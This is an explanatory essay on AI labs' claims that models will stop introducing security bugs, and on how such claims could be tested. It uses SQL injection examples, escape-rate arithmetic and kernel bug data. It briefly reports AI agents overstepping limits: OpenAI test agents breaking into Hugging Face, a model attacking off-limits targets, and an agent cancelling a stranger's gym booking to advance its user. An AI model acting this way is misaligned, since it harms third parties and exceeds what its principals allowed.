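# AI labs' promises that future models will not introduce security bugs, and how to judge them

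## What AI labs have said about new security bugs

AI models now write much of the world's new software, and the companies that build those models also sell tools that search software for security flaws. In 2026, two of these companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), told customers that AI would help stop new flaws before software reaches users. The strongest version of this idea is that future models will not introduce security bugs at all. What the labs have promised depends heavily on their exact wording and on a few terms that have fixed meanings in security engineering.

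### Vulnerabilities and how engineers record them

A vulnerability, also called a security flaw or security bug, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not permit. Take a website that shows customers their invoices. One line of its code, in the programming language Python, might read:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
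```

The line builds a command in SQL, the language that most databases understand, by pasting in whatever the visitor typed as a name. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` changes the command itself. It now asks for every invoice where the customer is x or where 1 equals 1, and since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's invoices. The repair is small:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
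```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database now receives the command and the name separately, and treats the name as plain text whatever characters it contains. For most visitors the two versions behave identically, so a test with ordinary names would pass both. (A customer called O'Brien would get an error from the first version, because of the apostrophe.)

The program can still be insecure after the line is repaired. If it doesn't check that the visitor is the named customer, anyone can read a neighbour's invoices by typing the neighbour's name. The SQL is valid, and this is a flaw only because the owner did not mean to allow it. A reviewer, human or machine, must therefore know the owner's intent to spot the problem.

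Engineers keep two public lists with similar names. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake. For example, pasting a visitor's input into a database command is CWE-89, SQL injection, and failing to check whether a user has permission is CWE-862, missing authorization. Researchers who test AI-written code sort their results by these types, as in *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026). The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products, each identified by a year and a serial number. CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge certificates and run a convincing fake of a bank's website, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May progress report on the company's programme to find flaws in widely used software.

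A count of CVE entries lags behind the number of flaws and falls short of it, partly because an entry appears only after somebody has found a flaw and reported it. For flaws in its own products, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It then checks that the flaw is real, judges its severity, and asks the reporter to keep the details private while it works on a fix. By convention, researchers publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Some fixes never get a public notice. By late May 2026, software maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and 65 of the 75 had a public advisory.

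It also matters whether a flaw is introduced, escaped or latent. An introduced flaw is one that a particular code change creates, an escaped flaw is an introduced flaw that passes every check and reaches users, and a latent flaw sits unreported in released software. A single mistake can be all three in turn. In April 2026, Anthropic described a flaw that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The flaw was introduced 27 years earlier, escaped with the next release and stayed latent for decades, although an attacker could have used it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

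### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The labs' announcements mention several different achievements, often in the same sentence. Each achievement concerns flaws at a different stage and would need its own kind of proof.

| Claim | Flaws it concerns | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Models find old flaws | Latent flaws | Confirmed reports of flaws in released software |
| Models fix flaws | Any flaw that someone has found | Patches that close the flaw and create no other |
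| Tools stop new flaws before release | Introduced flaws that would otherwise escape | Few or no escaped flaws in later releases |
| Models write no flaws at all | Introduced flaws | Code changes without vulnerabilities, before any review |

The labs' strongest results are in finding existing flaws. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were correctly rated. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised model, released on 5 November 2026, found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated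 high severity. All these flaws were in code that had already been released, and the code with the OpenBSD flaw was written long before any AI model could program.

Fixing bugs is slower than finding them. OpenAI wrote in *Daybreak* (2026), a post of 22 June about its security programme, that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." It reported that since March, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanning tool, Codex Security, as fixed, and the system had automatically judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. Anthropic reported that companies using its own tool, Claude Security, had made more than 2,100 repairs in three weeks to code they owned. In open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed. Many of these flaws were still early in the 90-day disclosure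 window, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

A patch is itself a code change, so a model that repairs one flaw can introduce another. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, discusses a 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password in which models tried to repair complex vulnerabilities. The models fully resolved the flaw without changing the program's behaviour in 26.0% of attempts. In 53.9% they left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. A review of the study published by the security firm Trail of Bits, which also works with OpenAI on patching open-source projects, found that some of the prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden testing. By its count, 86% of the patches blocked the attack that the testers supplied, but a patch can block one attack and leave another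 route open. Neither figure comes close to showing that models can repair code without adding flaws, let alone write all code without them.

The last two claims in the table sound the most alike but differ the most in substance. A tool that catches every new flaw before release can work even if the model that wrote the code constantly makes mistakes, whereas a model that wrote no flaws would make the tool unnecessary. The labs base their case for prevention on their success at finding old bugs. If a model can find a 27-year-old mistake in someone else's code, a developer can use the same model to check new code before anyone else sees it. This reasoning is sound, but a scan finds only the flaws that the scanning model can detect, and the next model may detect more. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had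 found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Months later, GPT-6 Cyber found 81. Riley does not say how many of those had entered Firefox since the spring, so the figure does not show how many flaws Mythos Preview missed. But the increase between the two Claude models is enough to show that a clean scan by the best tool available at the time is weak evidence that code has no flaws.

### The statements, from strongest to weakest

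OpenAI made the strongest statement in an unsigned post on 22 June 2026. The company presented an update to its Codex Security plugin as a way of finding and fixing existing flaws faster, "as well as automatically preventing new vulnerabilities from ever reaching production". Production is the live version of a program that its users depend on.

Taken at its strongest, this is a claim to prevent every new vulnerability ("ever") without any human step ("automatically"). But the words describe what a product is for. OpenAI did not state a rate of escaped flaws or a severity level below which flaws do not count, and it offered customers nothing if a flaw got through. The sentence is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the plugin prevents new vulnerabilities or only that it speeds up the work of preventing them. The plugin is a scanner, which examines code whoever or whatever wrote it, so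 OpenAI was not making a claim about the quality of the code that its models produce.

OpenAI's main qualification, in the same post, is that humans "remain in control of which findings to investigate" and of which changes to apply. A developer can therefore ignore a finding and ship the flaw. The plugin also checks only the code someone selects, which may be a whole codebase, part of one, or a single change. So a fair reading of the June line is that OpenAI promised to sell a tool that can catch new flaws before release, if the customer runs it and acts on its findings.

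Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a month older and more guarded. In the Glasswing update of 22 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that models of the Mythos class will ultimately let developers build "far more secure software by catching bugs before they are deployed". This is a prediction that could prove wrong, but it has no date. It is also only a prediction of improvement, since software could become far more secure and still ship with flaws. Catching bugs before deployment also implies that someone or something still writes them. Anthropic then warned that the interim period, in which people find vulnerabilities quickly and patch them slowly, "presents new risks". It ended the update hopefully, describing a world with much better-hardened code and much less hacking, but not one in which developers or their models have stopped making mistakes.

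Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, predicted at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 that AI could ultimately create a "permanent defender advantage". Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), a conference report of 24 June, quotes only those three words and paraphrases the rest. According to the report, Clinton expected software vendors to run AI systems at every stage from coding to deployment and to remove vulnerabilities before products reach customers, making attackers less likely to discover critical flaws just after a release.

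This claim is about defenders' position relative to attackers, so it is less bold than "permanent" makes it sound. Defenders hold the advantage if they usually find flaws before attackers do, or if attacks cost more than they yield. Either could be true even if software has thousands of flaws. The claim is also a forecast about the whole industry, which Anthropic could not bring about alone. In the same talk, Clinton warned that models whose weights anyone can download might reach advanced cybersecurity skills within seven to ten months. He expected a dangerous period before defenders gained the advantage.

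OpenAI promises less on its product page, *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, than in its June post. The page tells customers they can "Reduce the risk of re-introducing vulnerabilities by checking pull requests", which are code changes that developers submit for approval. This claims only that the tool reduces a risk, whereas the June post said it prevented an outcome. Taken literally, "re-introducing" also limits the claim to flaws that developers had already removed once, and excludes new kinds of mistakes. A customer could hold OpenAI to this claim more easily than to the June one, but would get less by doing so. In an earlier description of Aardvark, the forerunner of Codex Security, OpenAI said that it helps teams "find and fix vulnerabilities at scale" and did not mention prevention.

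The most modest statement is the only one with numbers for how well the checks might work. In *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, a talk in Las Vegas, Clinton (2025) guessed that human code review is "maybe 25% effective", since many reviewers simply approve complicated changes. He argued that a model that stopped 50% of bugs before release would be an obvious if incremental win. He wanted such checks in the developer's editor, at code review, and in staging, a test copy of the system where an automated attacker could probe the program before release.

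If 100 flaws are introduced, one check that catches 50% lets 50 through. Three such checks in a row would let through 12 or 13 on average, and it would take seven to bring the expected number below one. With only three checks, each would have to catch 90% of the flaws that reach it for one in a thousand to escape. This assumes each check catches the same share of whatever the earlier ones missed, which is generous because the same model used at each stage will tend to overlook the same things. Clinton's percentages were offhand estimates, and models have improved a lot since 2025, so the real catch rates may now be much better. The number of flaws that escape also depends on how many are introduced, and Clinton was talking only about removing them.

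### What the labs tell their customers to do

Both companies tell customers to check the models' work. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the product page for its scanner, warns that "Claude can make mistakes, so you should always review proposed patches", especially for critical systems. The product requires a human to approve every patch.

A longer set of recommendations dates from 10 April 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. In Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), the company advised organisations to find bugs before they ship them. It told them to scan their own code with the same kind of model that an attacker would use, and said that anyone who did only one thing from that part of the advice should do this. On patches that a model proposes, it wrote that the method "does not remove the need for review". The developer's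 job changes from writing a fix to verifying one, which Anthropic considers faster. (1Password's researchers disagree where complex flaws are concerned. Checking such a patch properly, they argued, often takes as much understanding as writing a good one.)

In other parts of the guidance, Anthropic assumes that some flaws will escape. It recommended blocking a code change when an automated check reports a flaw with high confidence. This threshold is sensible because people soon switch off a check that stops work over every suspicion, but it can let through real flaws that the check cannot identify with high confidence. The company wrote that developers should assume "bugs that reach production will eventually be found". It devoted a section to designing systems so that an intruder who gets in through one flaw cannot go far, with measures such as passwords and keys that expire quickly and services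 that accept connections only from named callers.

The most categorical statement about new flaws in the guidance concerns programming languages. Anthropic advised customers to write new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go, because a large share of severe vulnerabilities are memory errors that "do not occur" in them. It could be categorical because these languages prevent ordinary code from reading or writing memory it does not own, whoever writes the program. Anthropic did not similarly rule out any type of flaw on the grounds that Claude wrote the code.

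Anthropic can reasonably argue that its cautions about today's products do not contradict its May prediction, because it can believe in an unspecified future while telling customers to review every patch in the meantime. That defence is weaker for OpenAI, because its June sentence described a plugin released the same day. OpenAI's general view of security is closer to its cautions than to that sentence. "Security is a journey defined by continuous improvement," OpenAI wrote in its policy on reporting flaws in other people's software, where it also said it expects its models to detect more bugs, and more complex ones.

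### Models that write no flaws at all

None of these statements amounts to the last claim in the table, that future models will not introduce vulnerabilities. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published account of its security tools makes that promise, though an employee of one of the labs may have gone further in a talk or on a podcast.

In the launches of November 2026, "cybersecurity" refers to the models' ability to attack or defend systems, and to safeguards against misuse, rather than to the security of the code they write. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces improvements in coding and, separately, strong cybersecurity safeguards on Fable, the version open to everyone. Those safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model and don't guarantee that the programs it writes are secure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document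 for the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, uses the term in the same way, calling cybersecurity a "dual-use" domain, one where the same skill serves attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the capabilities that the company tracks for danger, along with biology and AI self-improvement, and a high score there means that the model is good at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a heading about "cleaner code style", but code with a clean style can still be insecure, like the short, readable invoice line above.

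OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* carries the subtitle "Advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents", where "aligned" means that the model attacks only the targets that a researcher has authorised. OpenAI had reason to work on this because in July 2026 agents in its test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an assigned task. For the new model, it built a test that surrounds a difficult assignment with easy targets that are off limits. GPT-6 Cyber attacked off-limits targets in 0.07% of runs, against 5.51% for its predecessor, and in none once OpenAI added its safety instructions, as Riley reported. That is a good result for keeping to authorised targets, but the test does not measure how often the model writes code with vulnerabilities.

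According to Riley, Google, whose DeepMind lab builds the Gemini models, gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. That decision does not commit Google to anything about the security of the code that Gemini writes.

OpenAI's June sentence is weaker than the flat promise. It describes the purpose of a scanner rather than measured results from the model that writes the code, and it depends on a customer running the scanner and acting on its findings. The invoice page suggests why a careful company might hesitate to make the flat promise. A model can learn never to paste a visitor's input into a database command, but it cannot tell from the code alone whether one customer is allowed to see another's invoices. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that this kind of gap will persist however capable models become, because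 no program or specification perfectly states what people want from it.

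## How to make "no new security bugs" a testable target

Suppose a lab promised outright that its model would introduce no security bugs, and a year later someone found a flaw in code the model had written. The lab could reply that the flaw was minor, that nobody could have exploited it, that the developer should have caught it, or that the developer had asked for exactly that. If nobody found a flaw that year, a critic would have as many ways to dispute the result. To test the promise, the two sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a flaw, when to inspect the code, whom to hold responsible and how long to wait.

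### Which flaws count, and against whom

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and most web servers, have a low threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability. Since 2024 they have given a CVE number to every fix with a plausible security consequence, whether or not anyone has shown that an attack would work. By this rule, they fixed 8,283 vulnerabilities in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026), a study of the kernel's records. (Anthropic's Claude models did the data analysis under Beale's direction.) A promise that covered only flaws that let an outsider take control of the machine would apply to just some of these.

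A rule based on what an attacker would gain if the attack worked is easier to apply than one that counts only flaws someone can exploit. A lab might prefer the second rule, but its results depend on who has tried, since failed attempts may show only that nobody has succeeded yet. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) recounts an example from netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. In January 2024 a maintainer noticed that the code failed to check whether certain lengths added up, fixed it, and noted that attempts to cause a crash had failed. A year later a security researcher found a way around the fix.

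Scanners also report many things that most people would not call flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo ran three AI models over the same code from three widely used open-source projects and got 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, problems no attacker could reach and behaviour the projects had documented, 121 potential issues were left. A lab and its critic could therefore quote figures for the same code that differ almost fourfold.

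It matters just as much when the code is inspected. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a test of four models in which 83% to 95% of answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that each task was designed to provoke. Those answers had not been reviewed. If a lab's promise covers released code instead, a customer with excellent reviewers can fix the bugs before release, and the promise will be met even though the model introduced them.

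Responsibility is harder to assign when a person gave the instruction. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran their attack partly from computers at the cloud company Modal. A Modal customer had published an address there that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. Modal's chief technology officer said that the company's own platform had not failed, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in a running log of AI security research. If a model had written the customer's program, the model would be responsible for the missing login if the customer had only asked for a service that runs code, but not if the customer had insisted on open access.

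A workable rule is to count any flaw that the model's instructions did not require as the model's, even if a person approved the change, because approval affects only whether the flaw reaches released code.

Applying this rule requires knowing which changes a model wrote, and public records don't show this reliably. The kernel project began asking contributors to label AI-assisted changes in January 2026 and gave up in October. About 10% of changes in one development cycle carried the label, but the maintainers believed that AI use was far more widespread. The label could also mean that a model had only found the bug or reviewed the patch. A lab's own logs would be more reliable, so an outside judge would need access to them.

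### Counting the flaws that escape

Once the two sides agree on what counts, the number of escaped flaws follows from three quantities:

E = N × p × (1 − d)

Here E is the number of escaped flaws, N the number of code changes, p the introduction rate, and d the share of introduced flaws that checks catch before release. The formula assumes one flaw per flawed change. If flawed changes contain two flaws on average, E doubles.

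Take some invented figures. Developers make 1,000,000 changes with a model that introduces a flaw in 1% of them, and their checks catch 95% of the flaws. The model introduces 10,000 flaws, the checks stop 9,500, and 500 reach users. Now a better model halves the introduction rate to 0.5%. Because code has become cheaper to write, developers make four times as many changes:

4,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 1,000

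The new model makes half as many mistakes per change, but users receive twice as many flaws. The lab could truthfully advertise the improvement while its customers' security got worse. To keep the number of flaws that reach users at 500, the checks would have to catch 97.5% of flaws instead of 95%. Even in the original example, they would have to catch more than 99.99% to bring the expected number below one.

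The three quantities also affect one another. When N rises, reviewers have less time for each change, so d may fall. Beale found that fixes to older kernel code tripled between the middle six months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Review almost kept pace, because the kernel had about 50% more reviewers and each did about 70% more. The share of fixes with a recorded review slipped from 54% to 49%, while the share with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%. Developers can review or test without recording it, so this is only indirect evidence about d. But when d is high, even a small drop matters, since a fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of escaped flaws.

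Progress on p can also lower d, because a model is likely to stop making obvious mistakes first. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 flaws in the invented example are obvious and the checks catch 99% of them, so 90 escape. The other 1,000 are subtle and the checks catch 59% of them, so 410 escape, which brings the total to the original 500. If the model stopped making obvious mistakes, its introduction rate would fall by 90%, to 0.1%, but the number of escaped flaws would fall by only 18%, to 410.

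The size of a change matters too. Beale counted follow-ups, which are later changes labelled by their authors as repairs to an earlier one. The expected number grew roughly as the number of lines to the power 0.7, so a change ten times as long needed about five times as many repairs. If this pattern also holds when developers deliberately split their work, dividing one change into ten would give each piece about a fifth of the original's follow-ups but double the total. Beale offers this as a prediction to test. If it is right, a lab could cut its rate per change by 80% while doubling its total number of bugs, just by having its model submit smaller pieces. A fair test therefore has to compare changes that do the same job.

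The hardest quantity to measure is d, because testers can only use flaws they already know about and nobody can count the flaws that every check has missed. Qu trained a small model, VulnBERT, on the kernel's history up to 2023 and tested it on changes from 2024. It flagged 92.2% of the changes known to have introduced bugs, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the others. That is a good result, but Qu warns that the model learned from bugs that people had found and may miss new kinds. Some of the other changes may also contain undiscovered bugs, so the catch rate for all bugs could be much lower than 92.2%.

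### What a clean record proves

A lab could avoid some of these difficulties by pointing to a long run of changes in which nobody has found a flaw. In the 1990s, some surgeons similarly reported new operations with no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30.

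The rule follows from a short calculation. If each change has a probability p of containing a flaw, the chance that n independent changes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean changes, the introduction rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a million changes would contain 1,000 flaws. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record is too short to tell. To bring the upper limit down to one flaw in a million changes, the lab would need three million clean changes.

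This assumes that the checker finds every flaw. If it finds only half, the detectable rate is p/2. The clean record limits that rate to 3/n, so the upper limit on p is 6/n. For the 3,000 clean changes, that is 0.2%, or 2,000 flaws per million changes.

It may be optimistic to assume that a single AI scanner finds half of the flaws. Echo's experiment turned up 121 potential issues, according to Mitchell. Of these, 100 were reported by only one of the three models, 20 by two, and one by all three. That is 143 reports in total, so each model found on average about 48 issues, or 39% of the 121. If a checker caught 39% of flaws, the limit after 3,000 clean changes would be about 0.25%. The real catch rate could be higher if many of the 121 are not true flaws, or lower if all three models missed others. Some of the disagreement may also be chance, since a second run of the same model can turn up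 different issues. Still, a developer who relies on one scanner could catch many more flaws by adding another company's model.

The calculation also assumes that the changes are independent and resemble the work that the promise covers. Both assumptions can easily fail when a model repeats the same mistakes. Suppose a model always makes the same security mistake in code for uploading files. A sample of 3,000 changes with no upload code could show no bugs, but the first customer who asked for an upload feature would get the flaw.

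### Why recent code looks cleaner than it is

Even a good checker needs time to find bugs. Qu traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel to the changes that introduced them. Half were found within about eight months, but some lasted so long that the average was 2.1 years. The oldest, a buffer overflow (a mistake that lets data spill into memory meant for something else), went unnoticed for 20.7 years. Most of the 125,183 were ordinary bugs, and only 158 had a CVE number.

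Vulnerabilities seem to last longer. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a study of open-source software, found that they lasted around four years on average. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Kees Cook (2016) recalled in *Security bug lifetime* that a 2010 analysis of the Linux kernel had found a lifetime of roughly five years.

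These delays make new code look better than it is. In Qu's data, bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those introduced in 2022 lasted only 0.8 years. Much of this apparent improvement arises because the data is right-censored. Qu collected it in January 2026, when bugs from 2022 were at most about four years old, so the average for that year leaves out any bug that will take a decade to find.

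Qu knew this and suggested a fairer measure, the share of bugs found within a year of being introduced. That share rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022, which Qu called real progress. But this measure also counts only the bugs found so far, so the 69% will fall as bugs from 2022 that take longer to find are discovered. The 0% for 2010 probably also reflects poor records. Developers rarely used the label that links a repair to its cause then, and even in 2015 only 4% of changes carried it, by Beale's count.

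Beale's figures compare changes at the same age, which avoids this problem. For every 1,000 labelled fixes that developers made to the kernel between 2018 and 2023, there were 24 follow-up repairs within 30 days, 64 within a year and 84 within three years. A judge who stopped at 30 days would have seen 29% of the three-year total, and one who waited a year would have seen 76%. There is no natural place to stop, because each doubling of a fix's age from three months to two years added another 11 or 12 repairs. The waiting period has to be a compromise that both sides choose beforehand, and a year is probably the shortest that would be useful.

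Waiting the same time is not enough if people search harder in some years than in others. From 2018 to 2025, kernel code of any given age needed fixes at a nearly constant rate. By the third quarter of 2026, code more than six months old needed them about three times as often, after adjusting for better record-keeping. The median age of the bugs that received a CVE number rose from just over three years to 4.9. People had become better at finding flaws in old code, and Beale considers the evidence that AI tools were the cause strong but circumstantial. Later changes around old code can also turn a harmless mistake into a harmful one, but that is unlikely to explain a sudden threefold rise in fixes.

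The same shift has affected small projects. In an August 2026 comment quoted by Willison, the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, said the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the last month. About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention. Judging rclone's code by the number of reports would give the false impression that it had suddenly become much less secure.

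Over the same months, new vulnerability fixes to the kernel began to look less buggy, although other new changes needed 10% to 20% more repairs than normal for their age. Vulnerability fixes from 2025 had 44 follow-up repairs per 1,000 within 90 days, while those from May to August 2026 had 25. A lab could cite the drop as evidence that AI-assisted fixes have fewer bugs, and it may be right. But Beale suggests that people may instead have turned their attention to old code, or that who writes fixes and how they label them may have changed.

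The number of quick repairs to new fixes hardly changed. It was about 29 a month in 2025 and between 24 and 37 a month from May to September 2026, while the number of fixes doubled and then tripled. This would happen if developers had a fixed amount of time for checking recent work, but also if the extra fixes were easy. If attention moved elsewhere, repairs to the fixes of mid-2026 should climb back to the usual level within one or two years. If the fixes are better, repairs should stay low. The first six-month results will be complete in late December 2026.

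The safest way to test an AI lab's promise is to compare model-written code with human-written code of the same age, where the same people have searched both for security bugs with the same tools in the same months.

### Secure according to which rules

In August 2026, an AI agent trying to get its user into a full gym class in Australia discovered that the booking system never checked who was cancelling a reservation. According to the agent's message, which Willison quoted, it tested this by cancelling the booking of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third.

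At a gym, the missing check is plainly a flaw, but the same code could be correct in a tool for reception staff, who need to cancel anybody's booking. This program and the invoice page that shows a neighbour's bills are secure or insecure only in relation to a specification, a statement of who may do what. A judge who writes the rules after seeing the code can condemn or excuse almost anything, so for a promise to be testable, the access rules must be written down before the model starts work.

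Even with a specification, no tool can correctly check every possible program against it. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem applies to any property of what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever leaks an invoice, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

If a perfect leak checker existed, we could use it to find out whether other programs ever finish. For any program A that never touches an invoice, we could write a new program that runs A and then prints everybody's invoices. The new program leaks exactly when A finishes, so checking it for leaks would reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every A, so a perfect leak checker cannot exist. An AI model is also a program, so this limit applies to it however intelligent it is.

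The theorem only rules out a checker that is always right about every program, so useful checkers are still possible. *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to a method of program analysis, lists the ways a tool can fall short: it may never finish on some programs, overlook some of the ways a program can run, or raise false alarms. Someone who wants no leaks can accept false alarms and reject any program on which the tool doesn't finish.

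A model that writes code also has the advantage of choosing what to write. If the checker can't approve one version, the model can try simpler ones until the checker can prove one safe, which is the idea behind formal verification. Rules about a program's text are even easier to check. For example, a tool can reject every line that builds a database command by pasting in text, though it will also reject some harmless lines. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the rule doesn't depend on what the program does. The theorem therefore doesn't refute a promise of flawless code, but no checker can discover that the owner forgot to write down a rule.

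### Code that becomes insecure without changing

A program can follow its specification and still become insecure because of a discovery made elsewhere. Encryption is particularly vulnerable to this because it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. McEliece, an encryption scheme that is nearly 50 years old, had withstood every attack and reached the final round of evaluation by NIST, the American standards agency. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published a new attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* reports that, by preliminary estimates, the attack reduced the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security thresholds. A program that implemented McEliece perfectly in July would have been less secure in September, with no change to its code.

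In a comment that Willison posted on 9 October 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green gave a 15% chance that people "functionally lose confidence in our existing public-key encryption algorithms". These algorithms let strangers agree on a secret over an open connection, as a browser does with a bank's website. Green gave a 1% chance that we live in "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which public-key encryption is impossible. In that world, no model could write a secure version of a program that relies on these algorithms.

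These are one expert's rough guesses. Green had been more hopeful in July, after Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and in a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither weakness affected systems in use. Green argued then that AI had become good at finding such weaknesses at a fortunate time, because the world was already moving to new algorithms. Green's October comment was that AI can produce surprises much faster than people can replace standards.

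The test should be whether code was secure by what was publicly known when it was written. If a model writes code in July and an attack nobody knew until August breaks it, it would be unreasonable to say that the model introduced the flaw. This exception needs narrow limits, or a lab could use it to excuse any flaw. It should cover new mathematical attacks but not a memory error that nobody noticed for 27 years, because programmers knew all along that such errors were dangerous. Both kinds of flaw harm users, so somebody should separately track how many programs new attacks have broken and how quickly their owners replaced the broken part.

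### Three versions of the target

The promise can now take at least three forms, which differ in how demanding they are and in whether anyone could ever confirm them.

| Target | What would refute it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Literally zero flaws | One flaw | A very long clean record, which can never settle the matter |
| Fewer flaws than skilled humans | An equal or higher rate on the same work | A clearly lower rate on the same work |
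| No flaws of a named type | One flaw of that type | A rule or proof that excludes the type |

A promise of literally zero new security bugs is the simplest to state and the easiest to refute, but no human programmer meets that standard. Even for kernel fixes of one or two lines, Beale counted 23 follow-up repairs per 1,000 within two years. Most of those repairs had nothing to do with security, but they show how hard it is to be right every time. A lab that promised zero would almost certainly fail, and customers would learn little from the failure, because one flaw in ten million changes would break the promise just as one in a hundred would.

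A comparison with skilled humans is more informative. It is also less sensitive to imperfect checkers, because a scanner that misses half of the flaws in both groups leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A model used as the scanner could miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, which would distort the ratio, so the model under test should not be the only judge. The sample need not be enormous. If people introduced flaws in 1% of changes and a model in 0.5%, a test with about 4,700 changes from each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

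The hard part is comparing similar work. In Beale's data, ordinary kernel changes needed more repairs than fixes did, 124 per 1,000 within two years compared with 77. But ordinary changes are longer. Among changes of the same size, up to 320 lines, fixes needed between 1.1 and 1.5 times as many repairs as ordinary changes. A comparison that ignored size would have wrongly ranked fixes as more reliable, and the same mistake could happen with a model that writes longer or shorter changes than people do. The target also doesn't account for the number of changes, so a lab could meet it while the total number of escaped flaws rose.

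A promise about a named type of flaw is the only one of the three that a lab could fully keep with present methods, because tools can enforce it. A company can forbid code that pastes user input into database commands, or require a memory-safe language and ban the sections where programmers can switch off its protections. The weakness is that the lab picks the type. In a recent test, models avoided SQL injection in 83.7% of the relevant tasks but avoided cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, in only 18% (Vonk, 2026, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*). Customers would do better to choose the types themselves, starting with those that have caused them the most harm.

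A lab could combine these ideas into a stronger promise, such as that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the changes its model writes for a particular company in the first half of 2027 will let an outsider read or alter data against the company's written access rules. A flaw would count unless the instructions required it, even if a person had approved the change. An outside team and scanners from several companies would search for flaws, and the count would stay open for three years. To support the promise with 95% confidence, the searches would need to find no flaws in about 30,000 changes, or about 60,000 if they detected only half of the flaws.

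## How AI models introduce security flaws, and what reduces them

How close a lab could come to keeping such a promise depends on why its model writes flaws. The model may repeat an insecure coding pattern from its training data, fail to apply a rule it has learned, or lack a fact about the customer's business. A fix for one of these causes can be useless against another. A request for a single web page illustrates the difference.

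### A page that shows an invoice

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a model to add a page that shows a customer an invoice, given the invoice number. The model writes this code, which uses Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    invoice = db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,)
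    ).fetchone()
    if invoice is None:
        abort(404)
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
```

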